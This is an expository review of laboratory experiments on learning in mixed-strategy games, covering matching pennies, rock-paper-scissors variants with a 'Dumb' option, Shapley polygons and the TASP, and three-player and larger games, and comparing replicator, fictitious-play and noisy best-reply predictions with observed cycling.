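The size of the regret seems to add little explanatory power. Zhao also fitted a simpler rule in which people move a fixed fraction of the way toward their best reply, regardless of how much they stand to gain. The regret rule explained 21 and 25 percent of the variation in row and column players' changes in continuous time, and 34 and 25 percent in rounds. The simpler rule explained 26 percent for both in continuous time, and 37 and 27 percent in rounds. So the evidence that people shift toward whatever would have paid more, known as directional learning, is stronger than the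 evidence that they shift further when they have lost more.

Without noise, the fitted regret rule settles into a cycle of fixed size around the equilibrium. In Zhao's simulation of the 800/200 game, paths approached this cycle whether they started inside or outside it. The cycle's radius was about 0.09, and going around it once took about 50 half-second steps.

That steady cycle probably comes from the step length. Under this rule, a player already close to the better choice has little left to regret, so moves away from the equilibrium slow down and moves back toward it speed up. In continuous time, this would slowly bring the state inward. Updating both sides at once in steps pushes the state outward, as it does under round-by-round replicator dynamics. The simulated cycle lies where the two effects balance, and shorter steps should make it smaller. The simulation therefore does not settle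 whether people would keep cycling without noise in their choices.

### Names for the players

Standard game theory treats the two players of the coin game as interchangeable. Eliaz and Rubinstein (2011), in *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle*, tested whether they are. In a story by Poe, a schoolboy wins all the marbles in the school by guessing whether other boys hold an odd or even number. Eliaz and Rubinstein wondered whether Poe had a reason to make the boy the guesser instead of the hider.

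Students at New York University played 24 rounds in fixed pairs and earned 50 cents for each win. One player chose first, but the other could not see that choice. Both could see the full record of earlier rounds. The payoffs were always those of matching pennies, but the descriptions of the game differed. In some sessions, a "guesser" tried to name the number, 0 or 1, that a "misleader" had chosen. In others, the players had no titles, and one won if the two numbers had an even sum. In a fifth version, the players spelled a two-letter word together, so neither was trying to match the other.

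| Description | Who moved second | Pairs | Rounds won by the matching player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser and misleader | Guesser | 55 | 52.6% |
| Guesser and misleader | Misleader | 29 | 48.6% |
| Even and odd | Even player | 29 | 54.2% |
| Even and odd | Odd player | 26 | 52.1% |

In the word game, the second mover won 51.1 percent of rounds, which chance could easily explain. Over all four versions, the player who aims to match won about 52 percent of rounds, a little more than two standard errors above half. That player won about 53 percent when moving second and 50 percent when moving first, so the advantage may depend on both the goal and the order of moves. These figures only partly support Eliaz and Rubinstein's conclusion that the matching player has an advantage whether moving first or second.

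The matching player's advantage could have two causes. Copying a predicted choice may be easier than choosing its opposite, so the mismatching player makes more mistakes. Being called the guesser may also encourage people to look for patterns, while a player called the misleader concentrates on seeming random. In simulations of a simple model, the matching player won 52 percent of rounds when that player thought strategically 30 percent of the time and the opponent only 10 percent. An advantage this small adds up over many rounds. A player who wins 52.6 percent of rounds would win about 70 percent of contests that end when someone is eight wins ahead.

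The advantage did not shrink in the second half of the game. A preference for one number does not explain it, because the guesser would win almost exactly half of the rounds based on the two players' overall frequencies of 0 and 1 alone.

In the first version, Eliaz and Rubinstein's pairs hardly cycled. Both players repeated their choices from one round to the next 31 percent of the time, both switched 19 percent of the time, and only one switched the rest of the time. Based on the published transition frequencies, these single switches went in the direction of best replies in about 25.5 percent of all rounds and in the opposite direction in about 24.3 percent. Zhao's pairs with definite choices, by contrast, turned clockwise four times as often as counterclockwise.

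Several differences could explain this. Zhao's players chose every six seconds, had unequal prizes, and saw a payoff table with their current cell highlighted, which may have made the better choice easier to spot. Eliaz and Rubinstein's players kept the same opponent for all 24 rounds and could study the full record, which gave them more reason to avoid a predictable response. In Mookherjee and Sopher's experiment, the choices of informed fixed pairs also depended little on their past choices.

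### Which setting suits which theory

Each theory assumes a particular kind of interaction, so an experiment tests it fairly only if the subjects interact in a similar way. The table pairs the main theories with the closest laboratory settings.

| Theory | What it assumes | Closest laboratory setting |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator and other sign-preserving dynamics | Two large groups whose members respond to average payoffs | Mean matching, continuous time, groups too large for tacit bargains |
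| Fictitious play between two people | Each tracks one opponent's whole record | Fixed pairs, separate rounds, displayed history |
| Gradual adjustment of one's own mix | People control their probabilities directly | Sliders |
| Reinforcement learning | People know only their own results | Random pairwise matching without a displayed history |
| Mixed or quantal response equilibrium as a description of strangers | Nobody can exploit another person's record | A new opponent every round |

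One justification for replicator dynamics is that people copy successful members of their own group. Players in these experiments couldn't do that, because they couldn't see whether anyone in their group was doing better. Zhao's screens showed players their opponents' choices and payoffs, and Friedman's history box showed only how the opponents had divided between the two choices. If such a group follows the replicator equation, the cause must be individual learning.

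In the large Bonn data set, subjects played in discrete rounds, with a new opponent each round and four people on each side. This design suits the stationary theories that Selten and Chmura wanted to compare. It is less suited to evolutionary dynamics, which describe large groups and average payoffs, and this may partly explain why replicator dynamics fit the data poorly.

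## What can larger games test that matching pennies cannot?

A direct test of learning theory would compare a game in which play should settle with one in which it should keep cycling. Matching pennies does not allow this comparison. Hofbauer and Hopkins proved that noisy best replies converge in every game of its type, whatever the prizes, and continuous-time replicator dynamics predicts closed loops in all of them. Giving one player extra options would not help, because fictitious play still converges if the other player has only two, apart from degenerate cases, as Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2013) note in *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play*.

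To test whether average play can fail to converge, experimenters need three options on each side or a third player. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever in some three-by-three games. In matching pennies, the frequencies of past choices swing less and less as the record grows. In Shapley's games, the players' runs of the same choice lengthen in proportion to the record, so the frequencies keep swinging and average play does not converge.

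If players give more weight to recent rounds, the runs stop lengthening and beliefs follow a fixed loop called a Shapley polygon. Average play then converges, but not necessarily to the mixed equilibrium. Michel Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins named its limit the TASP, for "time average of the Shapley polygon". When the TASP is far from the equilibrium, researchers can use average play to tell whether learning has failed to settle.

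### A stable and an unstable game with three options

Engle-Warnick and Hopkins (2006), in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, tested Shapley's idea with 128 students in Montreal, who played in fixed pairs for 100 rounds. In the unstable game, both players had the following payoffs.

| Own choice | Opponent: Left | Opponent: Center | Opponent: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 108 | 324 |
| Center | 432 | 0 | 108 |
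| Right | 108 | 405 | 0 |

The best reply is Center against Left, Right against Center, and Left against Right, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the stable game, only the column player had these payoffs, and the row player did best by matching the column player's choice. That game is a three-option version of matching pennies, and the convergence theorem applies to it.

The equilibrium of the unstable game repels learners only if their responsiveness to payoffs exceeds a threshold. Estimates from an earlier experiment on a different game fell on both sides of that threshold. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins therefore added a version of each game with payoffs almost twice as large, which put the threshold for the unstable game below all the estimates. Players saw only their own payoffs, which made tacit bargains difficult, but they could review all past choices.

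In the unstable game, average play was (0.29, 0.36, 0.35) with low pay and (0.31, 0.35, 0.34) with high pay. The equilibrium is (0.28, 0.33, 0.39) and the TASP is about (0.30, 0.34, 0.36). Both averages are closer to the TASP, but the two predictions are only 0.04 apart, and an even split fits the high-pay average almost as well as the TASP does. The largest departure from equilibrium was in the stable game, where column players chose Right about 35 percent of the time instead of the predicted 48 percent. Cycling could explain this departure, as it could for Zhao's pairs in the 800/200 game, because a pair that always plays best replies to the previous round would choose each option a third of the time.

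Players in every treatment chose the best reply to their opponent's last choice 6 to 20 percentage points more often than their overall choice frequencies would imply. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins also calculated a chi-squared statistic for each pair, which measures how strongly the two players' choices in the same round depend on each other. It averages about 4 if the choices are independent. The table gives the means over 15 to 17 pairs.

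| Game | Pay | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Low | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Stable | High | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Unstable | Low | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| Unstable | High | 4.3 | 8.8 |

Dependence changes over time in the direction that learning theory predicts, falling in the stable game and rising in the unstable one. But it is highest in the stable game with high pay, where theory predicts that choices become nearly independent. Two people playing matching pennies could therefore cycle strongly for 100 rounds even though their equilibrium is stable according to learning theory.

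### Rock, Paper, Scissors and Dumb

In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) chose games in which the two predictions are far apart. They added a fourth option, "Dumb", to rock-paper-scissors. The table shows a player's own payoffs in the unstable game, with the stable game's payoffs in brackets where they differ.

| Own choice | Opponent: Rock | Opponent: Paper | Opponent: Scissors | Opponent: Dumb |
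|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 90 (60) | 0 | 120 (150) | 20 |
| Paper | 120 (150) | 90 (60) | 0 | 20 |
| Scissors | 0 | 120 (150) | 90 (60) | 20 |
| Dumb | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Dumb is not the best reply to any single choice, but it pays well against a mixture of the other three. In the equilibrium of both games, players choose Dumb half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, and every option pays 45.

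The games differ in how the payoff from a tie compares with the average payoff from a win and a loss. In the unstable game, a tie pays 90, while a win and a loss average 60. If Rock becomes more common, Rock players meet one another more often and earn more, so Rock tends to spread further. In the stable game, a tie pays 60 and a win and a loss average 75, so a strategy becomes somewhat less attractive as it spreads. Neither effect can arise in matching pennies between two groups, because members of a group never play one another.

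In the unstable game, the Shapley polygon is a triangle. Suppose everyone believes that 69 percent of opponents will choose Rock, 8 percent Paper and 23 percent Scissors. Paper is about to become the best reply. As everyone plays Paper, beliefs move two thirds of the way toward certainty that opponents will choose Paper. When they reach 23 percent Rock, 69 percent Paper and 8 percent Scissors, Scissors becomes the best reply. Beliefs spend equal time on each side of the triangle, so the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP) is one third each for Rock, Paper and Scissors and zero for Dumb.

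Dumb disappears from this cycle because beliefs swing widely. Dumb pays 90 against an even mix of Rock, Paper and Scissors, while the others pay 70. Along the Shapley triangle, the best of the other three also pays 90, and with wider swings it pays more than Dumb. A low share of Dumb would therefore suggest that play was cycling widely rather than settling.

The experiment had 12 sessions of 12 people, who played against randomly drawn opponents for 80 rounds, except in one session that a tornado warning cut to 70. Every 100 points earned $2 in half of the sessions and $5 in the others. The mixed equilibrium predicts that players choose Dumb 50 percent of the time in all four treatments. Quantal response equilibrium predicts a share between 25 and 50 percent that is the same in both games and rises with pay. Noisy fictitious play predicts that higher pay raises the share of Dumb in the stable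 game and lowers it in the unstable one.

| Game | Pay | Share choosing Dumb |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | High | 26% |
| Unstable | Low | 37% |
| Stable | High | 38% |
| Stable | Low | 42% |

Players chose Dumb least often in the unstable game with high pay, as learning theory predicts. Neither equilibrium theory predicts the difference in Dumb's share between the two games. But even at its lowest, the share was far from zero, and it rose over time in every treatment, whereas the TASP implies that Dumb should eventually disappear from the unstable game. Cason and colleagues extrapolated the trend and estimated a long-run share of 22 percent for the unstable game with high pay. Average play in that treatment was also close to a quarter for each option, as random choice would produce.

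In the stable game, higher pay slightly lowered the share of Dumb, contrary to the prediction, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Weak responses to payoffs are the best explanation for how often people played Dumb. Under the logit rule, learners move away from the unstable equilibrium only if the precision parameter exceeds about 0.17. At that value, a 10-point advantage makes an option about 5.5 times as likely as its rival. Cason and colleagues estimated values from 0.01 to 0.07, at which the same advantage makes an option only 1.1 to 2 times as likely. Noisy fictitious play converges in both games when responses are that weak.

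Players' stated beliefs add to this explanation. With every choice, they reported how likely they thought each of their opponent's options was. They chose Dumb 41 percent of the time when it was the best reply to those beliefs and 26 percent of the time when it was not. After round 22, Dumb was also the best reply to the cumulative record of play in all six unstable sessions, usually by 2 to 8 points. Play had not swung widely enough to make Dumb a bad choice, so people had reason to keep choosing it.

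Small or fading cycles in matching pennies are consistent with the stability of that game's equilibrium, but these results suggest that people who respond this weakly might not cycle widely in any game.

### Bigger cycles in continuous time

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason and colleagues designed an experiment to make cycles easier to see. Each group of eight formed a single population and played three-minute periods under mean matching. Players chose a mix by clicking on a triangle whose colors showed how much each mix would earn at that moment, so they didn't have to calculate a best reply.

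All three games had the same equilibrium, with Rock and Paper at 0.25 each and Scissors at 0.50. In the unstable game, a tie paid 60, a win paid 6 or 12 more, and a loss paid 30 or 60 less. In the stable game, a tie paid 36, a win paid 30 or 60 more, and a loss paid 6 or 12 less. A second unstable game reversed the order in which the strategies beat one another, so play should rotate the other way.

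The 11 sessions also varied how people chose. In the slow treatment, a player's mix moved toward the clicked point, taking ten seconds to cross from one corner to another. In the instant treatment, it jumped there immediately. The other two treatments divided each period into 20 rounds of nine seconds. Players chose a mix each round in one of these treatments and a single option each round in the other.

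In continuous time, groups rotated in the predicted direction in every game, including the reversed game, where they rotated the opposite way. Sample periods of the slow treatment show 10 to 12 cycles in three minutes. The average states were as follows.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium, all games | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| TASP, first unstable game | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
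| First unstable game, instant | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| First unstable game, slow | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Stable game, instant | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Stable game, single options in rounds | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

The TASP predicted average play in the unstable games better than the equilibrium did. In the reversed game, it predicts more Rock than Paper, and the observed shares were 0.30 and 0.24. However, when people chose single options in rounds, average play in the stable game was also almost exactly the unstable game's TASP, although learning theory predicts that play in the stable game converges to equilibrium. An average near the TASP therefore does not prove that an equilibrium is unstable.

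The size of the cycles is better evidence. The average squared distance from equilibrium was larger in the unstable game than in the stable one in all four treatments, but always below 0.187, the value for the Shapley triangle. Replicator dynamics predicts that cycles in the unstable games grow until they reach the edges, but the observed cycles did not. Noisy best replies with fairly low precision fit better, since they produce a loop inside the Shapley triangle.

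Under best-reply dynamics, with or without noise in the choices, the cycles in the stable game should have died out. They shrank from the first period to the last in all 12 continuous-time blocks, but the groups were still about 0.1 from equilibrium in later periods. Cason and colleagues show that cycles can persist in a stable game if people adjust in large enough steps. Random variation in a group of eight could also sustain them. Steady rotation in matching pennies is weak evidence for the closed loops of replicator dynamics, because cycles also lasted in a game with a stable equilibrium.

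The researchers found no significant cycles when people played the stable game in rounds, possibly because the 20-round periods were too short. *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games* reports on 12 groups of six who played the standard game for 300 rounds against randomly drawn opponents. The groups averaged 8.5 net turns, or 0.029 a round. At that speed, 20 rounds would contain only about 0.6 of a turn. Even after 300 rounds, three of the 12 groups had a net rotation in the wrong direction.

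### Matching pennies with three players

James Jordan described a three-player version in *Three Problems in Learning Mixed-Strategy Equilibria* (1993). The first player wins by matching the second, the second by matching the third, and the third by differing from the first. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

If all three show heads, the third player loses and has reason to switch to tails. The second player then loses and should switch, and then the first should do the same. Now everyone shows tails, and the third player should switch again. The cycle passes through six of the eight possible outcomes, each with two winners and one loser. Everyone loses in the other two. Players who kept to the cycle would each win two thirds of the time, compared with half in equilibrium.

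To see why a third player changes the prediction, let u, v and w be the three players' deviations from one half. Near the equilibrium, noisy best replies give

u′ = −u + kv

v′ = −v + kw

w′ = −w − ku

where k measures how sharply players respond, as in the two-player game. The eigenvalues are −1 − k and −1 + k/2 ± 0.87ki. The real part of the second pair is positive when k is above 2, so the state spirals away from equilibrium. With two players, the real part is −1 for every k.

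The difference comes from the timing of the players' swings. In the two-player game, the incentive each player responds to runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of that player's own choices, so it moves play around the cycle without pushing it outward. With three players, the incentive is only a sixth of a cycle ahead, so half of its strength pushes each player further in the direction that player has already moved.

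*An Experimental Study of Learning and Limited Information in Games* (McCabe, Mukherji and Runkle, 1994) used this game to compare two theories of learning. Under naive Bayesian learning, which is close to fictitious play, the equilibrium is locally unstable. Under sophisticated Bayesian learning, players form beliefs about one another's payoffs, revise them after seeing the choices, and play an equilibrium given those beliefs. Their expectations should converge to the equilibrium if they can see everyone's past choices, even if they do not know the others' payoffs.

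The 1994 report concluded that seeing all the choices was enough for average play to fit the equilibrium. But in their later journal article, *An experimental study of information and mixed-strategy play* (2000), the same researchers found that the data rejected the equilibrium when players lacked full payoff information, though not when they saw all choices and knew everyone's payoffs. In *Learning to Be Unpredictable*, Mukherji and Runkle (2000) infer that players did not work out the others' payoffs through sophisticated learning.

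Average play that matches equilibrium is weak evidence in this game, because the six-outcome cycle also has each player showing heads half the time. The result with full information still counts against naive learning with sharp responses, which predicts that play moves away from equilibrium. It does not rule out naive learning with weak responses, because the equilibrium is stable when k is below 2. People who know the payoffs may also expect their opponents to exploit any pattern, and so avoid one. Mookherjee and Sopher's informed pairs also came close to independent choices, in a game whose equilibrium is stable. Near-equilibrium play in matching pennies may therefore depend on what people know about the game as well as on its stability.

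### Games with four and five options

With more options, the payoffs also predict which strategies should rise and fall together. Wang and Yao (2021), in *Human Social Cycling Spectrum*, examined this in data from six experiments on O'Neill's game, in which each player has four options and the equilibrium is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The state consists of eight shares, four for each side, and it may rotate in any of the 28 planes formed by plotting one share against another.

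For the fastest cycle near the equilibrium, replicator dynamics predicts that the strength of rotation in these planes is in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1 to 0. When the first option's share rises by 3 points, each of the other three falls by 1, so the first option's share swings three times as widely. The two sides are a quarter of a cycle apart. The loop is therefore largest in the plot of the two sides' first options, and there is no loop between two options on the same side. Wang and Yao found this pattern in the data.

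The ratio is weak evidence for replicator dynamics in particular, though. It arises because the shares add up to one and the three lesser options move together, so any rule that treats those three alike and makes the state rotate would produce it.

A stronger test is to change the payoffs so that the predicted pattern of rotation changes but the equilibrium does not. Wang, Yao and Wang (2022) did this in *Eigen mode selection in human subject game experiment* by varying one number in the payoff table of a five-option game, which left the equilibrium at one fifth for each option. Groups of six played 600 rounds, and their average play was consistent with the equilibrium in all five versions. In each version, the observed rotation was most similar to the pattern predicted from simple best replies, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.999.

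This experiment shows that payoffs can change how a group moves without changing its average play, as did Binmore and colleagues' games, in which reversing the payoffs reversed the rotation. The four-option and five-option games are both zero-sum, and replicator dynamics predicts closed loops near their equilibria, as it does in matching pennies. These games therefore test the direction and shape of cycles, but unlike the rock-paper-scissors experiments, they cannot compare stable with unstable equilibria.
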